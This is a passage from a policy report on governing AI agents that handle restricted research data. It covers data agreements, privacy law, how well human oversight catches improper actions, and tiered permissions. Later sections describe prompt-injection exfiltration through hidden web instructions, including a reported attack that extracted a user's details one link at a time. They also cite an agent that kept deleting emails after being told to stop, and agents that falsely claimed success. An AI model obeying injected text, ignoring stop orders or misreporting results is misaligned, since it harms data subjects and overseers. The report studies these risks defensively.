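With a local model, no outside recipient gets the data, provided the agent has no web search or connectors that send data elsewhere. The remaining terms still apply. Even if no data leaves the university, the agent breaches them by running on an unassessed workstation, working on a disease outside the approved project or trying to identify a donor.

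### How other data holders word their agreements

Researchers at the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) should never use restricted data with AI tools unless the data provider explicitly permits it, and they may not use any AI tools in NBER's "Aging" computing environment. NBER makes no exception for local models, so researchers still need the data provider's permission even if they argue that a local model has no outside recipient.

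NBER allows AI tools to help with code if the comments and outputs given to them contain no restricted data. This works well with a chat assistant because the researcher runs the code herself and decides what to paste back, but an agent usually runs the code and reads the output automatically. If the data were restricted, sending the provider the rows that broke a script, as in the heart-cell example, would violate NBER's rule even if the researcher asked only for help with code.

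Many agreements predate AI agents, so whether they allow an AI agent to access data depends on older terms. Salisbury University's *data transfer agreement* allows access by the recipient's staff, students and "agents" who need to use the data, or provide a service involving them, and who have duties consistent with the agreement. "Agents" here has its legal meaning of people or companies that act for someone else. An AI agent doesn't qualify because software can't take on a duty, but the company behind it might if its contract with the university included matching duties.

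MedBiquitous, a standards body for medical education, has published a much stricter agreement. Only people involved in the research at the institution may access the data, and sharing it with any outside person or organisation requires express written permission. A hosted model used under the same university contract could therefore be acceptable under Salisbury's wording but forbidden under MedBiquitous's.

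Some data holders have started to write terms for AI work. The cloud addendum of NIDDK, the NIH institute for diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases, asks researchers who build AI models to report the models' settings, code and accuracy. A laboratory should not take such a clause as consent to use a hosted agent, because it covers reporting on models the laboratory builds and does not give permission to send data to someone else's model.

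When an agreement does not mention AI or service providers, it is safer to treat the model's provider as a new recipient and ask the data holder. One objection is that this holds AI to a higher standard than email or file storage, which universities have long bought from outside companies. Data holders may also take weeks to reply. That delay is a real drawback, but it only postpones the work, and a laboratory that guesses wrongly can't retrieve the data it has sent. Data holders could reduce the delay by publishing a standard answer for each common arrangement.

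### Privacy law, export control and consent

Legal requirements apply whatever the data agreement allows. HIPAA applies to hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle identifiable patient records for them. Before a hospital sends such records to a hosted model, it needs a business associate agreement with the provider, a contract that binds the provider to protect the records. Researchers who want identifiable records generally need the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

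HIPAA also allows hospitals to release a limited data set, which omits names but may keep full dates and five-digit ZIP codes. The researcher who receives it must sign a data use agreement and ensure that any agents, in the legal sense, accept the same restrictions.

FERPA, the US student records law, generally requires written consent before a university discloses identifiable records. One exception lets an outside company count as a "school official" if it does work the university would otherwise give to its own staff. The university must directly control how the company uses the records, and the company may use them only for the purpose for which it received them. A company that trained its general AI model on students' essays and grades would struggle to meet those conditions.

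Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company that handles personal data on a university's behalf is a processor, which counts as a recipient of the data but not as a third party. If a European data agreement uses these definitions, a ban on sharing with third parties would not by itself exclude a model provider contracted as a processor.

A processor must have a binding contract, follow the university's documented instructions, get the university's authorisation before bringing in subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes responsible for that use in its own right under the GDPR. Coded patient records usually remain personal data when the university or the hospital can reverse the code, so removing names does not end these duties.

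Export controls mostly affect engineering and defence-related research. Under US rules, sending controlled technical data to a server abroad can be an export, and so can showing the data to a foreign national inside the United States. Before an agent uses such data with a hosted model, the university has to know where the provider processes the data and who can see them. Research intended for open publication is often exempt, but a sponsor's confidential designs are not.

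Separate US rules restrict the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data, including genomes, to countries such as China and Russia. NIH also bars institutions in those countries from its controlled-access data. A hosted model is therefore unsuitable for the genomes if its operator or a subcontractor works from one of those countries.

Participants' consent can allow fewer uses of their data than the law does. NIH sets limits on each genomic dataset based on what participants agreed to, and researchers must follow them. If donors consented only to research on heart disease, an agent may not test their genomes for links with depression, even on a local machine. When a laboratory collects its own data, the consent form may promise that only the research team will see participants' answers. A university contract with an AI provider can't override that promise, so the laboratory would have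 to use a local model or take the question to its ethics board.

Certificates of Confidentiality, which protect data in NIH's repositories, also forbid researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive information to anyone not connected with the research, with exceptions that include the participant's consent. An AI provider working on the project under contract might count as connected with it, but a company that receives the data through a personal account has a much weaker claim.

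### The patient records and the genomes

For dataset (c), the de-identified patient records, the laboratory first looks in the hospital's agreement for the clause on who may receive the data. The table shows how four kinds of clause apply to the three ways of running a model. The first three follow Salisbury, MedBiquitous and NBER, and the fourth uses the cautious rule for silent agreements.

| Hospital's wording | Hosted, with contract | Hosted, without contract | Local |
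|---|---|---|---|
| Service providers with matching duties may handle the data | Yes, if the contract's duties match | No | Yes |
| No outside person or organisation without written permission | Ask the hospital | No | Yes |
| No AI tools without explicit permission | Ask the hospital | No | Ask the hospital |
| No mention of AI or service providers | Ask the hospital | No | Yes |

Each "yes" holds only if the task fits the agreed purpose and the machine meets the agreement's security terms. HIPAA itself will probably not prevent the task, because the records could meet its de-identification standard, but the hospital's contract still applies.

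While she waits for the hospital's answer, the postdoctoral researcher can get help with code. She gives a hosted agent a folder containing the column names and a description of the task, but no patient data, then runs the finished script herself on the university's system. If the script fails on 35 rows, it should report the number and type of errors without printing the rows. She can inspect the rows herself and tell the agent that some dates have the day and month reversed. This takes longer than letting the agent debug the script alone, but no patient's record reaches the provider.

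The rules for dataset (d), the NIH genomes, are stricter. She may not use a hosted model through a personal account, and she must wait for NIH's written answer before using one under the university's contract. The principal investigator should send the request, because NIH does not accept postdoctoral researchers as principal investigators. She can use a local model on a compliant system to run analyses within the approved project. Any transcript that contains genome data needs the same protection as the original files and must be deleted when the project closes.

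The laboratory should also avoid giving one agent access to both the hospital records and the genomes. Suppose a patient with a rare heart condition appears in the hospital's records and also donated her genome. An agent that can read both could match them by diagnosis and birth year, linking her medications and test results to her DNA. NIH forbids researchers to use the genomes, alone or combined with other information, to identify participants, even if the hospital has given permission to use its own records.

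## Levels of human oversight and what they catch

NIH or a hospital may permit an agent to work on its data without specifying how closely a person has to watch the agent. The university then has to set the oversight level itself. Its choice protects the data only if the supervisor would notice a bad action in time to stop it.

### Four levels

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who use agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. The table uses the last three practices as oversight levels and adds approval of each action, which most products offer. These levels are a working synthesis, not a published standard.

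| Oversight level | What the person sees | When the person can stop the agent | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The next action, often without its history | Before every action | Only what the person has already approved |
| Approval at set points | A plan, or a request to take a listed action such as an export | Before the plan starts, or before the listed action | Everything since the last set point |
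| Live monitoring | A running display of actions | At any moment, if the person notices | The action on the screen and all earlier ones |
| Review afterwards | The results and a log | Too late for this run | Everything, including any export |

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher asks an agent to count how many patients take each drug and email only the totals to a co-author. The agent puts the totals in a spreadsheet but mistakenly copies the patients' rows into a second sheet. If she approves each action, she can object when the agent writes the file and again when it asks to send it. If she approves only exports, she sees a request to send a file whose name doesn't show that it contains patient records. If she monitors the agent live, the rows may scroll past in a second or two. If she reviews the log that evening, she can catch the mistake only after the co-author has received the records.

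Live monitoring also depends on a stop command that works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Requiring approval of each action can still leave gaps, because what counts as an action depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's manual approval mode prompts users before it runs commands or modifies files. Reading a file is not on that list, although with a hosted model it is the step that sends data to the provider. A policy that requires approval of each action therefore has to state whether reading a file counts.

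### The University of St. Thomas scheme

Few universities have published oversight levels for AI. The University of St. Thomas did so in June 2026, in *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers*. Its four tiers rank AI tools by what they can do, not by how sensitive the data are, and each tier has an approval level and a governance path.

| Capability tier | What the AI does | Human approval level | Governance path |
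|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Informational | Answers questions and generates content, with no power to act on systems | 0–1: read only, recommendations | Light governance |
| 2 Assisted enterprise | Makes recommendations inside workplace software, with limited automation | 1–2: recommendations, human approval required | Information access governance |
| 3 Agentic operational | Runs workflows, uses tools and may open local files | 2–3: human approval required, limited autonomous actions | Action governance |
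| 4 Autonomous institutional | Coordinates work across several university systems with little or no human intervention | 4: autonomous actions | Action governance and executive review |

A higher level number means the agent has more freedom, so "human approval level 4" involves the least human approval. Higher levels also require more scrutiny before deployment, and a tool that will act without human approval needs executive review first.

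The scheme's best feature is that a tool can change tier, which avoids the main weakness of approved-product lists. If the university turns on connectors or autonomous actions in an approved assistant, the assistant can move from Tier 2 to Tier 3 even though its name and vendor stay the same.

The scheme is incomplete for research data. An agent that opens local files falls in Tier 3 whether the files hold mouse data or patient records, and Tier 3 covers both required approval and limited autonomy. A researcher could therefore read it as permission to let the agent act alone on either dataset. The university would have to add a data tier to determine which level of oversight applies, and specify whether "human approval" means approval of every action or only some.

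### How often people catch a bad action

Developers' own figures suggest that people approve almost everything agents ask to do. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are careless. If 1 per cent of requests are improper, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent. To measure reviewers' attention, someone has to plant an improper request and see which reviewers stop it.

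Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse dangerous commands during a coding task. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

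A vendor published these figures to justify replacing approval prompts with its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a researcher with irreplaceable data. But the low catch rate early in the session is hard to dismiss, and approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many prompts, can't explain it. Five in six testers missed the command before fatigue had much time to build up.

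Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, probably explains part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Approval prompts create the same imbalance in effort, because approving takes one click, while refusing requires working out what the agent should do instead.

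The problem predates AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation erodes the skills operators need to take over when it fails. They also cite earlier work by Ben Green to support the point that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. The recent experiments add measurements of how often people fail at particular tasks.

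People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans will be matters of taste, since people expect to revise plans. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared.

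### Letting users write the rules

A university might try to avoid constant prompts by having researchers set their own rules in advance. Yan tested this in August with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, travel and personal data. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the task. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away, went beyond it.

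One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven improper ones, to them. The remaining 35 first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information.

| Group | Improper actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time |
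|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviewed first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The group that wrote its own rules did worst. After adjustment, its rate of blocking improper actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve every action. It also did worse than the model-reviewed group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the pattern held in the original randomised sample.

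The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to decide during the task. They then approved two-thirds of the improper actions they saw, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 improper actions that went ahead in this group. Every action involving private information was improper, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any proper action, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

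Yan's participants had nothing real at stake, and they set broad rules without knowing what situations would come up. A researcher who has read the hospital's agreement knows more about what to forbid. The result still matters for university policy, because "ask first" is a weak rule for an action that should never happen. If a data use agreement forbids an export, the policy should forbid it too, so that nobody can approve it in a hurry.

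### Harm that builds up over several steps

Approval prompts are badly suited to catching harms like the file with the hidden second sheet. Sending a file to an approved co-author is harmless in itself, but here it becomes a breach because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied this kind of failure with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55.0 per cent of these improper requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 32.5 per cent when they saw the exact action, the original instructions and a full chronological log. They approved 24.2 per cent when a redesigned record linked the pending action to the relevant earlier steps, stating for instance that an attachment came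 from raw invoice rows.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain because the margin of error includes zero. In the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 improper requests with either display.

The redesigned record gave participants better information, but they took longer to decide (a median of 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 for the ordinary prompt) and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

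Reviewing work afterwards gives people more time, but they still have to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes returned faulty code. They fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed all the visible checks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the failures, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is correct.

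### What 300 actions a day would cost

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day and three of them (1 per cent) are improper. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking each action needs 100 minutes a day. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the improper actions, three still get through in a five-day week, on average.

The 80 per cent is an assumption, and a generous one. The table repeats the calculation with rates from the experiments.

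| Source of the catch rate | Improper actions caught | Missed per day | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 80% | 0.6 | 100 minutes |
| Hossain and colleagues, redesigned record | 75.8% | 0.7 | 166 minutes |
| Yan, every action approved | 59.6% | 1.2 | 39 minutes |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 1.7 | 82 minutes |
| Anthropic, planted command | 13.6% | 2.6 | 100 minutes, at the assumed 20 seconds |

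The tasks differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. They also probably overstate how well a real reviewer would do. Improper requests made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and more than a third in Yan's, but this reviewer would see only one improper action for every 99 proper ones.

Now suppose that 12 of the 300 actions are exports, and the reviewer spends three minutes on each, or 36 minutes in total, and ignores the rest. Suppose also that careful review catches 95 per cent of improper exports, and that 1 per cent of exports are improper, the same rate as for all actions. The totals below cover 250 working days.

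| | Check all 300 actions for 20 seconds | Check 12 exports for 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time per day | 100 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Improper exports missed per year | 6 of 30 | 1.5 of 30 |
| Other improper actions missed per year | 144 of 720 | 720 of 720 |

Checking only exports takes about a third of the time and misses a quarter as many improper exports, but it leaves every other harm unchecked, such as the agent overwriting the heart-cell recordings, deleting files, calculating a wrong average or handing the task to another agent. With a hosted model, the agent could also send patient rows to the provider just by reading them, which the count of improper exports does not include.

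The scheme with less oversight is therefore acceptable only if something else prevents those harms. Having the agent work on a copy would protect the original data from being overwritten, and using a local model would avoid disclosing the data to an outside provider. Neither would catch a wrong average, so someone still has to check the analysis before the group relies on it.

### Approve every action, or set fixed boundaries?

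The argument for having a person approve every action on sensitive data is that nobody can undo a disclosure, so even one bad action is too many. A person who has read the hospital's agreement can also tell whether an analysis fits the purpose in that agreement, which software can't do. Anthropic's documentation lists sensitive work among the uses of the mode in which the user reviews every action.

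Yan's results give this position some support, since people who had to approve each action blocked the most improper ones. But they made only 18 decisions, in under two and a half minutes, and still let through two in five improper actions. The results are therefore evidence for close approval in short sessions, but not in sessions of 300 actions.

People may also bypass the approval step entirely. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If a university requires hundreds of approvals a day, researchers may work around the rule.

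Supporters of fixed boundaries would restrict what the agent can access and require approval only for the few actions that go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this approach for the company's coding agent, which works freely inside a closed environment and needs review for riskier actions. If the agent's account can't open the genomes, a tired reviewer can't expose them by approving a request carelessly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, adds that sending reviewers too many requests can make a system less safe, and that an attacker could deliberately flood them.

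The experimental evidence for boundaries is encouraging but narrow. Hossain and colleagues also built software that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. In tests on two small open models, it cut the number of runs in which an improper action went ahead from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But the software needed a complete record of the agent's actions. When parts were missing, it blocked so much that the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7 per cent.

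Companies now offer systems in which a second model, instead of a person, reviews an agent's actions at the boundary. OpenAI introduced such a reviewer for Codex in April, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a middle course between frequent approvals and unrestricted access. Anthropic's version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic says its reviewer does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

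That version also lets the agent read files without sending the request to the reviewing model, a gap that matters more for research data than for code. An agent could open the patient records while tidying a spreadsheet without triggering a review, so a university can't rely on this kind of reviewer to stop disclosure to a hosted model.

None of these experiments used research data, but together they support using boundaries wherever the harm can be defined in software in advance, such as opening a forbidden folder or deleting an original file. Human approval is more useful for the few decisions that depend on knowing the data, such as whether a table of results could identify a patient. Stanford, among others, has published a list of actions that require approval.

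A researcher could reasonably approve each of an agent's 20 actions in a short session with patient records, if she gives each one the time it needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the difficulty when it calls approval of each action impossible on a long task.

### What a reviewer needs

Knowledge of the data seems to matter more than practice with agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced Python programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The advanced and beginner groups had only seven and six people, however. For the patient records, the reviewer should be someone who would spot a count of one in a table, even if she has never used an agent.

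Review time is harder to prescribe. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent on the repair, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes would have helped. But they suggest that a reviewer who has 20 seconds for a script will catch little beyond obvious errors. A laboratory can estimate the review workload by multiplying the expected number of approvals by a realistic time for each. If the total exceeds the hours available, the laboratory should give the agent a smaller task.

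A readable record must show the original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and where the file's contents came from. Software outside the agent should produce it, because agents are poor at reporting their own failures. In tests described in *CURA* (2026), agents operating a computer failed 71 tasks but claimed success on 64 of them. A clear record has risks too. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a better view of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence. The reviewer should therefore open the file as well as read its summary.

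The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person supervising an agent is usually the one who wants its result. A postdoctoral researcher facing a paper deadline has a reason to approve an export, and a doctoral student may not feel able to refuse a request from the principal investigator. For sensitive exports, the laboratory could name a reviewer who doesn't depend on the result and whose refusal the project team can't overrule.

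That reviewer should be able to edit an action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can hand control back to a person, who changes the details of an action before it runs. The agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. With the drug totals, the reviewer could delete the second sheet, approve the corrected file and leave a record of who made the change.

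## Which delegations to permit at each tier

Even with a well-informed reviewer, a laboratory still has to decide which requests need review and which to refuse outright. The University of St. Thomas bases its approval levels on what a tool can do, while many other universities base their rules on the data. Stanford uses both, and its framework is the most developed published example in this comparison.

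### Stanford's risk levels and agent categories

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* gives each AI system one of three risk levels, based on the data it handles, the actions it can take, how independently it works and how easily someone could reverse what it does. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below.

| Risk level | Features, any one of which qualifies | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Serves internal information only; handles only Low Risk data; can only search, retrieve, summarise or cite; has no legal effect or outside exposure; is easy to reverse | Deployment checklist, a user who knows good practice, continuing reassessment by the owner |
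| Moderate | Analyses internal business data; informs internal decisions; uses tools in a limited way within defined workflows | Regular monitoring, accuracy tests, stated limitations, a feedback channel, a person to take over problems |
| High | Handles administrative, High Risk or protected health data, or uses tools that affect them; works across major university systems without human oversight; takes actions that are hard or impossible to reverse | Human oversight, notice to the data owner, a data risk assessment, yearly review, a tested kill switch |

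Stanford's privacy and information security offices carry out the data risk assessment. A kill switch lets an operator halt the agent at once and withdraw its permissions.

Each agent also belongs to one of three categories, depending on whom it acts for and who receives its output.

| Agent category | Credentials it uses | Main risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, such as a researcher's coding assistant | The user's own | Data leaving the university | Acceptable-use policy, training, list of approved tools, single sign-on, searches for unapproved software |
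| Internal workflow, such as a grant-processing assistant | A department's or service's | Powerful actions at scale | Least-privilege credentials, an isolated environment, human review, full logs, periodic re-review |
| External-facing, such as a program that enrols research participants | A system account | Legal, regulatory and reputational harm | Disclosure that it is AI, output filters, a named person on call, continuous monitoring |

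Stanford's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* sets the steps for deploying a system according to its risk level. Staff who want to use a low- or moderate-risk system complete a checklist, certify the system themselves and can start at once. A high-risk system, or any system from a company Stanford has not approved, also needs a data risk assessment. At each risk level, the steps are the same for all three agent categories, though the safeguards differ.

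Stanford also advises users to require human approval for external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, software deployments and updates to systems of record, which hold the university's official information. It calls the framework "not a policy or a mandate", although staff who certify a system inaccurately can face discipline.

### Where Stanford's levels overlap

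Because one feature is enough to qualify an agent for a level, the same agent can qualify for two. For example, an agent that only reads identifiable patient records and summarises them for one researcher fits Low because it is read-only, and High because it handles protected health information. A researcher who chose Low could start that afternoon, but choosing High would mean waiting for a data risk assessment.

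When more than one risk level fits, the safest reading is to apply the highest, as Stanford does for mixed data. Stanford also gives agents that call other agents the controls of the highest category in the chain. It does not appear to state such a rule for risk levels, so a university that borrows the framework should add one.

The framework also leaves out much ordinary research. It covers administrative data at any level, but research data only if they are High Risk or include protected health information. The heart laboratory's mouse data and cell recordings would probably fall outside it. For research data more generally, Stanford's *7 ways forward*, a set of training courses, teaches staff to match a dataset's risk class to an approved AI service. This matching controls where the data go, but not whether an agent may overwrite the only copy.

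The individual category suits a writing assistant better than an agent that analyses data. Stanford describes agents in this category as using the individual's own work product, with possible damage limited to that individual. But the postdoctoral researcher's agent would inherit her access to the patient records and the genomes. Under the framework, every agent it covers should have least-privilege access, but in practice hers also needs the internal workflow safeguards, especially restricted credentials and an isolated environment.

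### Approval of one exact proposal

*Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) sets out the controls that agents would need before working on data from GlueX, a nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. It divides what an agent can do more finely, into five classes.

| Capability | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read and discovery | Find runs, calibrations and documents | Authorised records only, with sources identified and no side effects |
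| Proposal | Draft a correction to a run record | Fixed content, checked for form and conflicts, with no implied approval |
| Execution request | Start a registered analysis | Only listed workflows and versions, with limits on settings and computing resources |
| Approval support | Summarise differences for a reviewer | May recommend, but cannot approve or waive a failed check |
| High-impact action | Publish, delete, change access or approve a calibration | Normally kept from autonomous agents, with explicit human confirmation |

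The most useful idea for a university is to separate proposing from acting. For consequential changes, a person approves one exact proposal, and the agent cannot alter it afterwards. Suppose an agent proposes to swap the day and month in 35 rows of a file, and the researcher approves that list. The agent would need new approval to change a 36th row. With an ordinary prompt such as "Fix the dates?", one click could approve changes to any number of rows.

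Tying approval to a specific proposal prevents the agent from adding a sheet to a spreadsheet after a reviewer has checked the file. The reviewer could still make a bad decision, such as approving the file without noticing the patient rows on its second sheet.

Panta and colleagues also want each workflow to have an owner with scientific authority over it before an agent may run it, because an existing script may not be the right one. In any research group with ten years of old scripts in a shared folder, an agent could pick one with an outdated correction and still produce a plausible plot.

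The paper proposes these controls but does not test how well they work. Broad permission to search is less risky at GlueX than in a hospital dataset because detector data describe particles rather than people. A university can adopt the approval rule without the broad read access.

### A permission table for four tiers

Wharton has published a table of permissions for four classes of data and three kinds of AI account. A commercial account may access only Low data. An account with university protections may also access Moderate data, and one that retains no data may access personal and student records in the Moderate class. None of the three may access High data. The table specifies where data may go but does not distinguish between reading a record and deleting it.

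The table below adds the missing actions. It is this report's own synthesis of the published rules and the evidence on oversight, and no university has adopted it. "Set points" and "each action" refer to when approval is required.

| | Tier 1 Public | Tier 2 Internal | Tier 3 Confidential | Tier 4 Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the model may run** | Anywhere | Local, or hosted under a university contract | Local, or hosted under a university contract if the data holder agrees | Local, unless the data holder approves a named provider in writing |
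| **Read** | Review afterwards | Review afterwards | Set points | Each action |
| **Compute** | Review afterwards | Review afterwards | Set points | Each action |
| **Write** | Review afterwards | Review afterwards | Set points | Each action |
| **Export** | Set points | Set points | Set points | No |
| **Delete** | Set points | Set points | Set points | Each action |
| **Pass on** | Set points | Set points | Set points | No |

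Each entry in the table is the stricter of two minimum levels of oversight, one set by the data tier and the other by the type of action, except for the two refusals in Tier 4. The tier minimum is review afterwards for Tiers 1 and 2, approval at set points for Tier 3, and approval of each action for Tier 4. The action minimum is review afterwards for reading, computing and writing, and approval at set points for exporting, deleting and passing on.

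When an agent reads, computes or writes in Tier 3, the set points for human approval are the plan, which lists the files and the analysis, and the script, before it runs on real data. The agent needs separate approval each time it exports data, deletes data or starts another agent, and that approval covers only the exact file or instruction the approver saw.

Tiers 1 and 2 get the same oversight because they differ mainly in who may see the data, which the choice of model controls. Exports need approval even in Tier 1, since an agent can email a wrong figure in the researcher's name. Live monitoring is never the minimum requirement because a person watching a screen may not react before the action finishes.

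Approving each action works only for short sessions. For a longer analysis of the genomes, the researcher should have the agent write the script without access to the data, then review and run it herself.

Some entries in the table are less strict than other universities' rules. UVM's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, an early release from August 2026, bars unsupervised actions on sensitive data, which fits Tiers 3 and 4. But it also keeps a person involved in data modifications generally, and the University of Birmingham gives its agents' connections read-only access unless someone approves a case for writing. The table lets an agent write without prior approval in Tiers 1 and 2, provided it saves new files or changes a copy. Requiring approval for every harmless file would take attention away from reviewing exports, where it is needed.

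Wharton's ban on High data looks stricter than the table's Tier 4 column, but Wharton's guidelines do not address the main kind of agent that column allows, which is a local agent that stays within one system.

### How to apply the table

The university should refuse any use that a law, funder, contract or consent form forbids. For any other use, it should apply the strictest of the oversight levels required by the data's tier, the action and the account the agent uses.

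The order matters because closer supervision cannot make up for a missing permission. If a hospital forbids AI tools, using one is a breach even if a researcher approves every action.

The highest tier of data an account can reach sets the oversight level for every session that uses it. The postdoctoral researcher's ordinary account can reach Tier 4 data, so she would have to approve every action the agent takes to plot mouse data, and the agent could not email the plot to anyone. It would be much easier to set up an account that can open only the mouse data.

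Published advice differs on whether agents may use a person's account. Wharton's suggested policy would ban agents from a user's ordinary login session, while Stanford accepts their use of one for individual agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions its holder has authorised. The rule here allows agents to use an ordinary account but makes doing so inconvenient, which gives researchers a reason to ask for a restricted one.

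### Two permitted actions can add up to a leak

The rule fails when it checks each action separately. Suppose the hospital allows a local model to analyse its patient records, and the laboratory lets agents browse the web. The postdoctoral researcher asks an agent to count patients by drug and look up any drug codes it does not recognise. The agent may read the Tier 3 records because she approves the plan, and it may also read web pages because they are public.

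One web page about drug codes contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to check a code by opening, for each patient who takes the drug, a web address that ends with the patient's birth year, postal area and diagnosis. The agent opens the addresses, and the site's owner finds the patients' details in the server's log. The software handles each request as a page read, so nobody treats it as an export. Running the model locally does not prevent the leak, because the data leaves through the web tool.

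Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker might control, and a way to communicate externally. Web access provides the last two. Willison notes that an agent can also leak data by loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

A case that Willison reported in July 2026 shows how little outside communication an attacker needs. Anthropic's Claude had a web tool that could not open addresses the model composed itself, which blocked the simplest form of the attack, but it could open links found on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and an instruction to find the user's profile by following them. Claude spelled out the user's name one link at a time, and Paul also extracted the user's home city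 and employer. Anthropic has since closed this gap.

### A limit on combinations in one session

The remedy is to limit what an agent may combine in one session, meaning a run in which the model can still draw on everything it has read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's account. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

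- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the inclusion of changes among the three, because an injected instruction can make an agent delete files as well as steal them.

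The drug count could then take one of three forms. The agent could look up the codes in a session without patient records. It could analyse the records alongside a downloaded code list, with no outside connection. Or it could use only a code list that the hospital supplied and vouched for, which removes the untrusted text. Meta also allows an agent to use the web and then open private data in the same session, provided it loses outside communication before opening the data. The order can't be reversed, because an agent that has read the patient records could send them out once it goes online.

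A new session helps only if it carries nothing over from the earlier one. If the agent saves notes from the web and loads them alongside the patient records, the notes may contain the attacker's instruction. The researcher should treat these notes as untrusted text and keep the outside connection closed.

Universities need a stricter version of Meta's rule for research data. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, such as putting a patient's details into a search query. The rule also makes an exception for supervised sessions, but people often approve bad requests, so supervision is not enough to protect confidential data.

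The other gap concerns sessions without private data. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to treating the combination of untrusted text and the power to change things as safe. Even if no data is stolen, a hidden instruction in a downloaded manual could make an agent overwrite the laboratory's cell recordings.

The permission table therefore needs this limit:

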